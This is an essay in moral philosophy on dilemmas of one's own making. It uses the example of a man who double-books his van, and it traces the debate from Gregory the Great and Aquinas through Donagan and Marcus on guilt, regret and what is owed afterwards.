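# Moral dilemmas of one's own making, and what is still owed for having made them

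## What a self-made dilemma is, and the terms needed to discuss it

In moral philosophy, a self-made dilemma is a choice between wrongs that someone faces because of a wrong she did earlier. Much of the literature calls it "self-imposed", and the usual example is a pair of promises. Suppose a man promises Ann on Monday that she can have his van on Saturday. On Wednesday Ben asks for it for the same day, and the man promises it to him too, though he remembers his promise to Ann. By Saturday neither has released him, so he must break one of the promises.

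Nearly everyone will agree that his promise on Wednesday was wrong. It is the prior wrong, the act that created the predicament. Philosophers disagree about whether he can do anything right on Saturday and what he will owe to the person who goes without.

Medieval theologians argued over cases of this kind, but the modern debate is recent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, Kant, Mill and the British moral philosopher W. D. Ross assumed that an adequate moral theory would not allow for genuine dilemmas, and philosophers have challenged that assumption only in the last sixty years or so.

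### What makes a choice a dilemma

In philosophy, a dilemma is a situation that meets four conditions: the agent is required to do each of two things, she can do either, she cannot do both, and neither requirement overrides the other. This is narrower than the ordinary sense, in which any hard choice is a dilemma. The van owner clearly meets the two conditions about ability, since he can hand the keys to Ann or to Ben but not to both. The other two conditions need more care.

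Two duties can conflict without creating a dilemma if one overrides the other. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind. The man ought to return what he borrowed, and he ought to protect people from harm. Hardly anyone finds the case difficult, because protecting people matters more and he can return the weapon when his friend recovers. The same would be true of the van case if Ann needed the van to get her father to hospital and Ben wanted it to fetch some garden chairs. But the owner would still be in trouble of his own making and would still have to answer to Ben, so it is useful for the term "self-made dilemma" to cover apparent dilemmas as well as real ones.

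One might also doubt that the owner has two duties. Thomas Hobbes held that an earlier covenant makes a later one void. On this view, the owner had already given Ann his right over Saturday, so he had nothing left to give Ben. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, disagrees. He imagines promising to have lunch with one friend and then promising to help another, John, move house at the same hour. John cannot move without the help, so the later promise may well be the one to keep. But the lunch promise does not disappear. It would still make sense to turn up for lunch just because one had promised, wrong to let one's own convenience settle the matter, and appropriate to feel guilty towards the friend left waiting. Owens treats these as the signs of an obligation, and both promises have them. This seems right about the van, since Ben knew nothing of Ann and would be astonished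 to learn that the owner had promised him nothing.

Some of the disagreement over whether dilemmas exist comes from different senses of "required". McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, uses "ought" to mean what a person ought to do all things considered. It would be startling if two requirements of that strength could not both be met. Owens follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in using "obligation" for something weaker, which a person can have towards someone even when, all things considered, she ought not to fulfil it. Conflicts between obligations in Hart's sense are common and often trivial, as in Owens's example of a lunch date that clashes with collecting a child from school. So a philosopher who denies that there are dilemmas and one who finds them everywhere may be talking about different things.

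Moral dilemmas also have to be distinguished from ignorance about which option is right. The owner may not know whether Ann or Ben needs the van more, but one need may still be greater. Philosophers call this an epistemic conflict, and both sides of the debate accept that there are many of them. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) explains why they are a different problem: a person who does not know which option is right is liable to choose the wrong one, but at least one of her options is not wrong.

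### Dilemmas that the world imposes

The two best-known moral dilemmas in the modern literature are not self-made. In one, Sartre (1946) described a pupil who came to him for advice during the German occupation of France. The pupil's elder brother had died in the offensive of 1940, his father was inclined to collaborate, and his mother lived only for him. He could stay and help her to live, or leave for England and join the Free French Forces. Staying would certainly do her good, while leaving might do far more good or might end with him in a Spanish camp or doing office paperwork. Sartre told him that he was free and must choose, because no general rule could settle the question.

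The student's case is a little imperfect as an example of a dilemma because it depends so much on his uncertainty. Some would say that he should fight if he knew he would make a difference to the war, and put his mother first if he knew he would not. William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* provides a clearer case. A guard in a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and which will die. If she refuses, both will die. Both demands on her come from the same principle, that a mother must protect her child, so it is hard to see how one could override the other. Those who deny that there are dilemmas usually answer that Sophie's real duty is to save one child or the other, and that she fulfills it whichever child she names.

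The van case is closer in structure to Sophie's than to the student's, because a single principle, that people should keep their promises, supports both Ann's claim on the owner and Ben's. The owner differs from Sophie in how he got into his dilemma. Nobody can tell Sophie that she should have avoided hers, because the guard forced it on her, and for this purpose other people's wrongdoing counts as part of the world. The student did nothing wrong either.

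A dilemma is self-made only if the person facing it did something wrong that helped to cause it. Suppose that another man owned two vans, promised one to Ann and one to Ben in good faith, and lost one of them to a thief on Friday night. His promises are part of why he now has to disappoint somebody, but he did no wrong in making them, so his dilemma is not self-made. The case of someone who forgot the first promise when he made the second is harder to classify, and depends largely on whether he should have remembered.

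McConnell thinks the distinction matters a good deal. He keeps the phrase "genuine moral dilemma" for predicaments that arise through no fault of the agent, and he leaves open whether a person can, by doing something forbidden, put herself in a situation where every option is wrong. If self-made dilemmas were the only kind, he argues, nobody would conclude that moral reasoning is incoherent. He quotes the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who holds that such cases are not disturbing because a person has to do something wrong to get into one. This is a fair reply to a worry about the consistency of ethics, but it doesn't help the van owner, who is already in such a dilemma and has to act by Saturday.

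### Regret, agent-regret and guilt

Suppose the owner lends the van to Ann, Ben spends the day at home, and the owner feels bad about it. Much of the argument over dilemmas is about which bad feeling is fitting. A feeling is fitting, roughly, if it is accurate about its object, whether or not it is useful or admirable to have. Feelings such as guilt and regret can be hard to tell apart by how they feel, and mild guilt may hurt less than strong regret. It is easier to distinguish them by the belief each involves.

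Regret involves the least. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave its central thought as "how much better if it had been otherwise", and *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret* starts from that formula. The formula doesn't refer to fault, or even to the person who feels the regret, so Ben's sister can regret that he lost his Saturday. A person can also regret something she was right to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows the case of an army medic who must amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. She will regret the pain intensely but will not think that she did wrong. Richardson (2025), in *An encompassing account of regret*, makes the same point about anyone who knowingly picks the lesser of two evils. The lesser evil is still an evil, and one can regret it without thinking the choice mistaken.

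Agent-regret, a term that Williams introduced, adds to regret the thought "I did it". His example is a lorry driver who, while driving with perfect care, kills a child who runs into the road. A bystander can regret the death, but only the driver can regret having killed the child. Wojtowicz insists in *The Purity of Agent-Regret* that the driver can feel this while being sure he was not at fault, though some philosophers think agent-regret requires at least a suspicion of fault. The van owner's position is somewhat different, because the driver was unlucky, whereas the owner knew in advance that he would let somebody down and then chose whom. Wojtowicz mostly sets such choices aside, because knowingly doing what one will regret raises separate problems.

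A person who feels guilt believes that she has done something wrong and takes responsibility for it. Guilt is fitting only if that belief is true. "Remorse" is often used for the same feeling.

Guilt is surely fitting for what the owner did on Wednesday. Whether it is fitting for what he did on Saturday depends on whether he did wrong then, which is the point in dispute. McConnell raises this objection against philosophers who argue that dilemmas exist because people feel guilt after hard choices. If the feeling is regret, it proves nothing about wrongdoing, and if these philosophers call it remorse, they have assumed what they set out to show. In a note he adds that remorse may be appropriate for someone who got into the predicament by doing something forbidden, such as knowingly making conflicting promises. That makes the inference even weaker in self-made cases, because the owner will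 have Wednesday to feel guilty about whether he picks Ann or Ben, even if what he does on Saturday is beyond reproach.

### Residue as a feeling and residue as a debt

Philosophers call what remains after such a choice the moral residue, or the remainder. They use these terms for either an emotion that it is fitting to have or a duty to explain, apologise, compensate, or make it up to someone.

Feeling guilty and owing someone amends often go together, but either can occur without the other. Ross described a person who breaks a fairly trivial promise in order to help someone in need. She did nothing wrong and has no reason to feel guilty, but she should still make it up in some way to the person she let down. *Rectification and remainders* (Card, 1998) describes guilt as something that can continue after compensation, restitution or even punishment. The van owner could still feel guilty after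 paying for Ben to hire another van, or he could feel nothing and still owe Ben the money.

Duties of this second sort are also weaker evidence of wrongdoing than they seem. The philosopher Simon Blackburn gives the example of a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team over Belinda, then takes Belinda aside to encourage her and give her some tips. The coach faced no moral conflict and did nothing wrong, and making it up to Belinda is ordinary decency. So if the owner owes Ben an explanation, or even a favour, that alone does not show that lending the van to Ann was wrong.

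### Two questions about the owner

Whether the owner can act rightly on Saturday is a separate question from what he owes afterwards. Even if he finds the right thing to do, he may still owe something for having created the dilemma.

Christopher Gowans gives one reason to keep them apart. He thinks the important issue is whether some conflicts make wrongdoing unavoidable, not whether some cannot be resolved. The owner might correctly conclude that Ann should have the van and still wrong Ben by acting on that conclusion. Owens makes a similar argument with a case about a scarce drug. If you must share it among sick strangers and cannot save them all, you might ask the ones you fail for their understanding. But suppose you had promised the drug to one group and then discovered that it would save more lives elsewhere. Even if you are certain that you should save the greater number, Owens thinks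 that by doing so you wrong the people you promised, and that you should ask them for forgiveness.

One could reply that the duty to save more lives leaves you no choice, just as a breakdown on Saturday morning would leave the van owner none. Owens answers that an accident that prevents us from keeping a promise relieves the guilt of breaking it, while a good reason for breaking it does not. His answer relies on a reaction that not every reader will share. But the van owner's case does not depend on it, because the owner must also account for what happened on Wednesday.

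The double-promiser and the man who lost a van to a thief face the same choice on Saturday, and if Ann has the better claim, both should lend the van to her. But Ben can complain to the double-promiser that he never had a van to offer, and he cannot say that to the man whose van was stolen. Acting well on Saturday does not answer that complaint. Owens considers a similar thought about a man who knowingly borrows more than he can repay. Perhaps he ought now to repay one creditor rather than the other, but because he created the conflict himself, he has no justification to offer the one he lets down. Owens goes further and holds that obligations can conflict in this way even when nobody is at fault. The double-promiser can therefore owe Ben something even after doing the best thing open to him on Saturday, though what he owes in money is a separate question.

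If instead everything he could do on Saturday is wrong, it is still an open question whether he owes amends for one wrong or two.

Philosophers and theologians have taken four main positions. Thomas Aquinas and other medieval theologians held that the owner is trapped only as long as he holds on to the fault behind the conflict, a condition they called perplexity *secundum quid*. The American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus and Williams hold that the conflict is real and that the owner should have kept himself out of it. Others, including Thomas Hill, hold that some right act is always open to him on Saturday, however he got there. Virtue ethicists such as Rosalind Hursthouse accept that one act may be the best he has left, but doubt that he necessarily deserves credit for doing it.

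## The medieval view: the dilemma lasts only while the fault behind it lasts

Medieval writers on self-made dilemmas mostly discussed cases involving oaths, church offices and mistaken consciences. Some of their best cases came from Gregory the Great, pope from 590 to 604. In his *Moralia*, a commentary on the Book of Job that Lectionary Central publishes in English, he describes how the devil knots sins together so that a person who tries to escape one gets caught in another.

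He gives three examples. A man swears to keep a friend's secrets, then learns that the friend is sleeping with a married woman and trying to kill her husband. He must either break his oath or become an accomplice by staying silent. Another man wants to give up his own will and live under a religious superior, but he chooses the superior carelessly and is then ordered to neglect God's business for worldly business. A third buys a high church office. He later regrets it and wants to resign, but fears that abandoning his flock would be a worse sin than keeping an office he paid for.

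All three men helped create their own dilemmas. Gregory blames the second man's indiscretion and the third man's ambition, and the first should perhaps not have sworn to keep secrets he had not yet heard. Gregory advises committing the smaller sin if there is no way to avoid sinning, just as, he says, a man walled in on every side jumps where the wall is lowest. He does not say which sin is smaller in any of the three cases.

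Gratian, a twelfth-century church lawyer, turned this advice into a rule in *The Treatise on Laws*, which opens his *Decretum*, a collection that became the standard textbook of medieval church law. The treatise is divided into short sections called distinctions, and the thirteenth begins by allowing no dispensation from natural law, except perhaps when someone has to choose between two evils. Besides Gregory, Gratian cites a church council at Toledo on people who have sworn to commit a crime. The council reasoned that a person who breaks such an oath causes two wounds, by offending God and staining himself, while a person who keeps it causes three, by showing contempt for God, harming his neighbour and injuring himself more deeply still. It concluded that he should break the oath.

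Gratian limits the rule to a person's own sins. In the Book of Genesis, Lot offers his daughters to a mob to protect his guests, and Gratian quotes Augustine's verdict that nobody should imitate him. I may choose the lesser of two sins when I would otherwise commit the greater, but I may not sin to stop you from doing something worse.

On this view, a person who chooses the lesser sin to avoid a greater one still sins. Gregory's example comes from St Paul, who allowed people to marry if they would otherwise fornicate. Paul called this an indulgence, and Gregory reasons that nobody needs indulgence for something wholly innocent.

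### The glossators look for the way out

Later lawyers wrote notes around Gratian's text, and their collected notes became known as the Ordinary Gloss. They thought he was wrong here, and one wrote that he made his exception "badly".

Their first argument was that someone really caught between two sins would be forced to do evil, yet God punishes only what people do voluntarily. Their second was that every law must be possible to keep, so a law that someone could not help breaking would not be a proper law. They concluded that the dilemma exists only in the mind of the person who thinks he is in it, and that it comes from foolish opinion.

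The glossators then went through Gregory's examples. The man who swore secrecy should first urge his friend to stop. If that fails, he may report a crime that he can prove, because oaths were not meant to bind people to wickedness, or he may warn the husband without naming anyone. The man with the bad superior promised obedience only in what is lawful and honest, so he owes none when the order is plainly against God, but he should obey if he merely has doubts. The man who bought his office should leave it and spend his life in penance. The glossators disagreed about whether he needs the pope's permission. One thought he does not, because the office is something like stolen goods, which a thief must return at once.

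The answer about the oath is convincing, because hardly anyone would now think that a promise of secrecy obliges a person to let a murder happen. The answer about the office is weaker. The man in Gregory's example was worried about what would become of his flock, and the glossators do not tell him, unless consulting the pope is meant to settle that.

Holopainen (2012) explains in *Moral Dilemmas in Medieval Thought* that Gratian's view and the glossators' view reached later thinkers with equal authority. Two influential works of thirteenth-century theology, William of Auxerre's *Summa aurea* and the *Summa Halesiana* associated with Alexander of Hales, agreed with Gratian that people can find themselves in situations where some wrongdoing is inescapable, and both advised choosing the lesser evil. The Majorcan philosopher Raymond Lull also thought that people get trapped in such situations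 and then need God to get them out.

The glossators also discussed the men who had Christ put to death in the belief that their law required it. These men sinned by killing him, but they would have sinned against their consciences by sparing him. The glossators replied that the men should have consulted the apostles or the scriptures. That was a way to correct their false belief, but it doesn't settle what they could do while they still held it.

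### Aquinas on the mistaken conscience

Aquinas took up that problem in Question 17 of *De veritate*, his disputed questions on truth, where he asks whether a mistaken conscience binds the person who has it. By "binds" he means that the person sins if he goes against it, which leaves open whether he does well if he follows it.

Aquinas gives the example of a man whose conscience tells him that he has a duty to fornicate. If the man refuses, he sins, because he chooses to do what he believes is against God's law. If he obeys, he also sins, because fornication really is against God's law and he ought to have known that. Aquinas himself raises the objection that a mistaken conscience of this kind cannot bind, because the man would be "perplexed", unable to avoid sin whatever he did, and Augustine had written that nobody sins in what he cannot avoid.

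Aquinas replies that the man can correct his conscience instead of obeying or defying it, and once he has corrected it he can refuse to fornicate without sinning. He is therefore perplexed only *secundum quid*, on the condition that his error remains, and not *simpliciter*, or without qualification.

Aquinas accepts that, given some condition, a person may be unable to avoid sin. His second example is a man who has a duty to give alms but means to do it out of vainglory, the desire for empty praise. If he gives with that intention, he sins, and if he gives nothing, he fails in his duty. He can avoid both faults by dropping the intention and giving the alms.

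If the almsgiver keeps his intention, he will sin whatever he does with his money. But he can give up the intention, so he can avoid sin, and Augustine's principle still holds. Once the fault is gone, the almsgiver does what he was going to do anyway, but for a better reason, while the man with the mistaken conscience refuses to do what he had thought was his duty.

This works only if the person can take the way out without sinning. For Aquinas, a man whose conscience rightly forbids adultery would sin if he tried to escape its demands by persuading himself that adultery is fine, but the man who is wrong about fornication can change his mind without sin. Aquinas therefore says that a correct conscience binds in every event and a mistaken one only while it lasts.

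One might object that people cannot drop a belief simply by deciding to. Aquinas partly answers this in an article of his later *Summa Theologiae*, *Whether the will is good when it abides by erring reason?* (in English at the Christian Classics Ethereal Library), where he distinguishes two kinds of mistake. A man who thinks he ought to go to another man's wife has no excuse, because he is bound to know the law that forbids it. A man who mistakes another woman for his own wife, through no negligence, is excused because he is wrong only about a circumstance. He can follow his conscience innocently, so he never faced a dilemma.

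Only the first man is in trouble, and his ignorance is "vincible", meaning that he could overcome it. His ability to find out the truth is part of what makes him guilty, but it also gives him a way out, so Aquinas denies here that he is in a dilemma. This seems reasonable for someone who has a week to think, but it is harder to accept for someone who must act within the hour and whose error would take months of study to correct. On Aquinas's account, such a man will sin because of his own negligence, though by then he can do very little about it.

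### The priest and the slanderer

In another article of the *Summa*, *Whether wicked men sin in administering the sacraments?*, Aquinas applies the same reasoning to priests. A priest in mortal sin, the gravest kind, sins further if he administers a sacrament. If his office requires him to administer it, he also sins by refusing. Aquinas answers that such a priest is not perplexed *simpliciter* (without qualification), because he can repent and then do his job lawfully. He is perplexed only if he wishes to remain in sin.

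This case is closer to the van owner's, because the priest's trouble may well have begun with something he did last week. He cannot undo the act, but in Aquinas's theology it leaves him in a state of sin, which repentance can end.

Aquinas makes an exception when a child is dying and even a lay person would be allowed to baptise it. The sinful priest may then baptise the child without sinning, even if he has not repented, because he is helping someone in need and not exercising his ministry. Aquinas concludes that one of the two supposed sins is not a sin in these circumstances, much as the glossators did with the oath of secrecy.

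Aquinas faced a harder problem over restitution, the duty to give back what one has wrongly taken, because that duty arises only after the damage is done. He holds that restitution is necessary for salvation, and in *Whether restitution of what has been taken away is necessary for salvation?* he considers two objections. A man who has taken a limb or a life cannot give it back. And a man who has ruined somebody's good name by telling the truth could apparently restore it only by lying, so a duty to restore it would put him in a dilemma, since he would have to sin to fulfil it.

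In his reply to the first objection, Aquinas says that someone who cannot restore the equal of what he took must compensate as far as he can. For a lost limb, the offender might give the victim money or some honour, as much as a good man would judge right. Catholic Treasury Network's *Restitution*, a modern summary of Aquinas's teaching, gives the general rule that one must return the thing itself or, if that is impossible, its equivalent, as far as one can.

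Aquinas replies to the second objection that the man owes no restitution if he revealed the truth justly and in the proper way. If he revealed it unjustly, he must do what he can to repair the other man's reputation without lying. He can say, for example, that he spoke wrongly or that he defamed the other man unjustly. If that doesn't work, he must compensate him in some other way.

Aquinas reduces what the slanderer owes to something he can do, then looks for a way to do it without committing another wrong. He does not say that the slanderer is trapped only while he clings to some fault, and the slanderer may already be thoroughly sorry.

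### Causes that repentance does not remove

The mistaken conscience, the vain intention and the priest's state of sin are all present causes that the person can remove. The van owner's dilemma has a different sort of cause, because however sorry he is by Friday night, Ann and Ben will both still expect the van in the morning.

The owner cannot simply take back the second promise either, because it gave Ben a claim that only Ben can give up. He should surely call Ben, explain, and ask to be released. But if Ben refuses or doesn't answer, the owner can do nothing more to cancel the obligation, so he cannot undo the cause of his dilemma.

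The contrast is not perfectly sharp. Repenting of his bribe has not freed Gregory's bishop, but he can still hand back the office. The glossator who compared the office to stolen goods was treating the cause of the dilemma as removable. A man who has promised to sell the same painting to two buyers, and has been paid by both, can return the second buyer's money, though that may not be enough if the buyer wants the painting.

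The glossators' approach to oaths does not help the van owner much. They could set aside an oath to conceal a murder plot because concealing it would be wicked. But lending Ben a van is innocent in itself, and if it is wrong on Saturday, that is only because Ann also has a claim to the van.

According to Schenk's *Perplexus supposito quodam* (1990), Aquinas did recognise conditional perplexity in cases with a past cause. Schenk lists the lasting effects of past wrongdoing that the person now regrets, alongside a mistaken conscience and an evil intention that the person still has. If Schenk is right, Aquinas's category is wider than his answer about fornication and alms suggests.

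The wider category needs a different defence. In *De veritate*, Aquinas satisfied Augustine's principle by pointing to something the man could do now. Someone who already regrets what he did, and still cannot escape its effects, may have no such option. To say that this person still sins, Aquinas would need to hold that being able to avoid the sin earlier is enough. That is a much bigger claim, because it means a person can be guilty of something he could not help at the time.

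### Donagan on promises and consistency

The philosopher Alan Donagan accepted the bigger claim in *The Theory of Morality* (1977) and in a 1984 paper, *Consistency in Rationalist Moral Systems*. He used Aquinas's terms but called a person perplexed *secundum quid* if his predicament results from his own earlier wrongdoing, whether or not he can still remove its cause. A man who has knowingly made two incompatible promises is therefore perplexed *secundum quid*, because he will do wrong on Saturday whichever promise he breaks, and he could have avoided this by not making the second.

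Such cases mattered particularly to Donagan because he was defending a moral theory that derives a number of strict prohibitions from the principle that we must respect human beings as rational creatures. A theory with many strict rules looks likely to contradict itself. One of his safeguards was St Paul's principle that we must not do evil so that good may come of it, which means that a duty to help people never requires us to do something forbidden. Strict prohibitions also rarely conflict with each other, since a person can usually obey them all by not acting.

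Promises are an exception, because they commit us to doing things, and nothing stops a person from making more of them than he can keep. Donagan responded that it is wrong to make a promise without good reason to think one can keep it, and that promises made in good faith come with conditions that both sides understand. Those conditions excuse the man whose van was stolen, but not the man who promised the same van to two people. An innocent promiser should therefore never find that he must do wrong.

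Donagan did not think it counts against a moral theory if it implies that someone who has already done wrong will do wrong whatever he does next. A code with only two rules shows why. The first is to keep our promises, and the second is not to make a promise that we cannot keep together with those we have already made. On Saturday the van owner cannot fully obey the first rule because he broke the second. Apart from accidents, which the understood conditions cover, anyone who obeys both rules can always go on obeying them.

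For Donagan, a moral theory is inconsistent if someone who had always obeyed it could find himself unable to keep doing so, but not if he could no longer obey it completely because he had already disobeyed it. The same is true of ordinary rules. If a library tells me to borrow only one book and to return every book in person on the day it is due, and I borrow two books due on the same day from branches at opposite ends of the country, my difficulty in returning them does not show that the rules are inconsistent.

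Donagan's test is stricter than Marcus's, which counted a set of rules as consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible circumstances. But, like Nagel's remark about such cases, it does not help the van owner on Saturday, and Hill later objected that a morality must guide wrongdoers too. At most, Donagan's position offers the owner a version of Gregory's advice about the lowest wall, but adds that he must take the blame for his dilemma.

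### Whether Aquinas would have agreed

Donagan presented his position as Aquinas's own, and some historians have agreed. M. V. Dougherty makes the fullest case in *Moral Dilemmas in Medieval Thought* (2011). Holopainen explains that Dougherty set out to confirm Donagan's reading against modern philosophers who had claimed Aquinas's support for their belief that innocent people can face real dilemmas. Dougherty argues that every real dilemma in Aquinas results from an earlier moral failure.

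William Mann, one of the philosophers Dougherty criticised, had doubted in an earlier paper that Aquinas held any such general view. In his review of Dougherty's book, *Moral Dilemmas in Medieval Thought*, Mann concedes that Dougherty has assembled powerful evidence. On Mann's reading now, Aquinas no more believes in dilemmas *simpliciter* than we believe in reptilian mammals, but dilemmas *secundum quid*, like criminal mammals, can and do exist.

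One case Mann discusses shows how Aquinas dealt with innocent people. A priest at Mass has a duty to drink the consecrated wine left in the chalice, but he learns that someone has poisoned it. If he drinks it, he kills himself or tempts God to save him by a miracle. If he doesn't, he seems to fail in his duty. The priest has done nothing to bring this about, so Aquinas cannot call him perplexed *secundum quid*. Aquinas says instead that there is no dilemma, because the duty to drink the wine does not extend to poisoned wine.

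Mann still has doubts about Jephthah. In the Book of Judges, Jephthah vows that if God gives him victory he will sacrifice the first creature he sees on his return home, which turns out to be his daughter. Mann points out that Aquinas implies in one article of the *Summa* that Jephthah should not keep the vow, but writes in the next that every vow must be kept. Mann thinks it equally possible to interpret the two passages as fitting Donagan's reading or as not fitting it. He thinks neither Aquinas nor Dougherty fully deals with the problem.

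The two articles can be reconciled fairly naturally if only a valid vow must be kept and a vow that turns out to require killing one's daughter is not valid. Jephthah would then have only one duty, to spare her, and his case would be like that of the people who swore to commit a crime. If the vow binds him, he faces a dilemma, and it matters whether he was at fault in making the vow. Aquinas thought he was, and quotes St Jerome's remark that Jephthah was foolish to make the vow, because he lacked discretion, and wicked to keep it. The dilemma would then be self-made, and its cause irreversible, like the van owner's. Aquinas would face a real counterexample only if the vow was both blameless and binding.

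### Capreolus and the sinless way out

Even if every dilemma in Aquinas is self-made, that does not settle whether a person in one always has a permissible option. The almsgiver plainly has one, but it is much less clear whether someone whose fault lies in the past does. According to Mann, Dougherty finds no answer to the general question in Aquinas's writings.

Mann reports that by the time of Johannes Capreolus (1380–1444), a tradition had grown up among some of Aquinas's followers which held that the agent can resolve every dilemma without having to choose the lesser of two evils. This is a surprising change from Gregory, who had told people to choose the lesser evil, as someone trapped inside a wall would jump where it was lowest.

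Capreolus's claim could be true of the van owner in two ways. The owner might always be able to remove the cause, or he might have an innocent option even though the cause remains. The first is not very plausible, because Ben may refuse to release him. The second is more promising, and Aquinas's account of restitution suggests how it might work. The man who ruined a reputation must repair it as far as he can without lying, and Aquinas does not treat the part he cannot repair as a new sin. Similarly, one could say that the owner's wrong was complete on Wednesday. On Saturday he must do whatever he still can for Ann and Ben, and he does no further wrong if he lends the van to one and does his best to compensate the other.

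Augustine's principle supports the same conclusion. If nobody sins in what he cannot avoid, then the owner does not sin on Saturday merely by breaking one promise, because by then he cannot avoid breaking one. He might still sin by choosing for a bad reason, or by not bothering to warn Ben. Anyone who follows Donagan has to read the principle more loosely, so that a person can sin in what he could have avoided at some earlier time. If I miss my train because I left home late, no one thinks it a good excuse that the train had gone by the time I reached the platform. But it is natural to blame me for leaving late, and rather odd to blame me again for not being on the train.

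### The part that luck plays

Timothy Dunn raises a different objection in his dissertation, *Moral Dilemmas and Moral Luck* (2001). He argues that anyone who believes in dilemmas, even if only in dilemmas *secundum quid*, must also believe in some kinds of moral luck, or moral responsibility for things beyond one's control.

Luck can determine whether an earlier fault leads to a dilemma, even though the agent could have avoided the dilemma by avoiding the fault. Suppose that on Wednesday two equally careless men each promise their van to two friends for Saturday. On Friday one man's second friend calls to say she no longer needs it, so he keeps his remaining promise and wrongs nobody on Saturday. The other man gets no such call and has to let somebody down. If Donagan is right, the other man does a further wrong that the first does not, and the only difference between them is a phone call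 that neither controlled. Mann touches on the same possibility when he wonders whether, for Aquinas, some sins lead to no dilemma at all, which he supposes would be a version of moral luck.

A defender of Donagan can reply that the second man knowingly took the risk, but the first man took the same risk. The defender could also accept that luck makes a moral difference. Many people think that a drunk driver who kills a child has done something worse than one who gets home safely, even though both drove equally badly. Others think that only the harm is worse. Dunn examines several arguments for moral luck in the circumstances a person faces and finds that they all fail, though he allows that there may be better ones. He suggests that the deepest objection to both dilemmas and moral luck is a concern for justice, since it seems unfair to hold someone responsible for what was not in his control.

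The objection is much weaker against what Aquinas wrote about alms. Luck may determine whether a vain man ever meets a beggar to whom he owes something, but when he does, he can put his vanity aside and give. The van owner has no comparable remedy, and if he is guilty of a second wrong on Saturday, it will be partly because Ben's plans did not change.

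## Marcus and Williams: the conflict is real, and the agent should have avoided it

Dunn thought that anyone who believes in dilemmas must hold people responsible for things they do not control. The American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus had already accepted something close to this. In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) she argued that we act in a world we only partly control, so even a person with complete knowledge and a perfect will could find that doing one thing she ought to do stops her from doing another.

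Marcus was arguing against a view she found in Ross, R. M. Hare, John Rawls and others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus*. On that view, a moral code is inconsistent if its demands can ever conflict, and philosophers should repair it by ranking its rules or adding exceptions. Monkman (2018), in *Damned If You Do, Damned If You Don't*, describes another group of her opponents, the intuitionists, who think the conflict arises because we don't know which duty matters more. On both views, someone who chooses correctly has nothing to feel guilty about.

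Marcus found it incredible that extra rankings and exceptions would always give us a better reason for one option than for the other. Ranking the rules doesn't help when a single rule produces the conflict, as it does for the van owner. A code with enough exceptions to cover every case might also be too complicated for anyone to learn. Greenspan (1995), in *Practical Guilt*, suggests that dilemmas may result from having social rules simple enough to teach.

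### The card game

Marcus illustrated her idea of consistency with a deliberately silly card game. Two players split a shuffled pack and turn up their top cards together. One rule gives the trick to a black card over a red one, and the other gives it to the higher card, whatever its colour. If neither rule applies, as when both players turn up red twos, they go on to the next pair. But if one player turns up the ace of hearts and the other the two of spades, the two rules give the trick to different players.

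Marcus argued that these rules are consistent, because the cards could fall so that whenever a black card meets a red one, the black card is at least as high, and the players could then finish the game without conflict. She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises there, and inconsistent if there is none.

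The rule that we should keep our promises passes this test, because in some possible world nobody makes promises that clash. The van owner's trouble on Saturday therefore does not refute the rule. Marcus goes further than Donagan, since she would say the same about Sophie, who has broken no rule.

The test is so easy to pass that passing it is little reason to accept a code. A code that told people to return whatever they borrow, and also never to return it, would apparently count as consistent, because there is a possible world in which nobody borrows anything. The test does answer the charge that a single dilemma refutes a moral code. Opponents who still want to derive a contradiction have to add principles from deontic logic, the logic of obligation, and Marcus rejected some of those principles.

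Consistency of this kind is also of little use to someone who has to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dilemmas gives the example of a defence lawyer who owes confidentiality to her client and candour to the court. If her client lies under oath, she cannot honour both duties, and knowing that they would never conflict if clients did not commit perjury does not help her decide what to do.

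Marcus also held that when two duties conflict, each remains in force even if we act on the other. The van owner can lend the van to either Ann or Ben. If he lends it to Ann, he cannot lend it to Ben, but only because of his own choice, and Marcus did not think that such a choice could cancel a duty. The owner ought to have kept his promise to Ben and could have, so he should feel guilty that he did not. An opponent will say that the owner only ever had a duty to lend it to one of them. Marcus's argument does not rule this out, because it assumes that he had two duties.

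### The duty to keep out of dilemmas

If dilemmas are real, people will sometimes have to feel guilty about situations they did nothing to bring about. Marcus thought this guilt was useful because its unpleasantness motivates us to follow what she called a second-order principle, that we should arrange our lives and institutions to minimise conflicts between our duties. We might be able to do this by changing our circumstances, even though we cannot change the duties themselves.

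Institutions can sometimes do this better than individuals. For example, the legal profession could decide in advance whether confidentiality or candour takes priority when a client lies, so that lawyers would know what to do.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Marcus, she conceded in *More about Moral Dilemmas* (1996) that the principle is burdensome and supererogatory, meaning that following it is good but not a duty. She saw a tension between living a rich and fulfilling life and avoiding moral conflicts. Someone determined to avoid every conflict would do well to have no children and few friends.

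This concession affects which dilemmas count as self-made. Suppose a nurse with a small child takes a job that sometimes calls her in at night, and one night the child is ill and the ward is desperate for staff. If she had a strict duty to avoid conflicts, she arguably broke it by taking the job, and her dilemma is her own fault. If avoiding conflicts is supererogatory, she did nothing wrong, which seems the better verdict, since otherwise almost anyone with two responsibilities would be to blame whenever they clashed. Either way, the van owner did wrong on Wednesday by ordinary standards, because he promised Ben something he had already promised to Ann.

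By Saturday, it is too late for him to follow the second-order principle. It helps to explain what he did wrong on Wednesday, but it often gives him no reason to prefer Ann to Ben. It might occasionally favour one of them, for example if letting Ben down would force Ben to break a promise of his own. The principle may still give him a reason not to make things worse. He should phone Ben before Ben turns down the offer of another van, and he should not placate him by promising a weekend that somebody else may already have.

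Marcus thought that when both options are morally acceptable, we may choose between them by considering what kind of person we want to be and what kind of life we want to lead. This seems like reasonable advice for Sartre's student. It is less appealing in the van case, where Ben might feel that a man who has double-booked his friends should not choose between them by reflecting on his own character.

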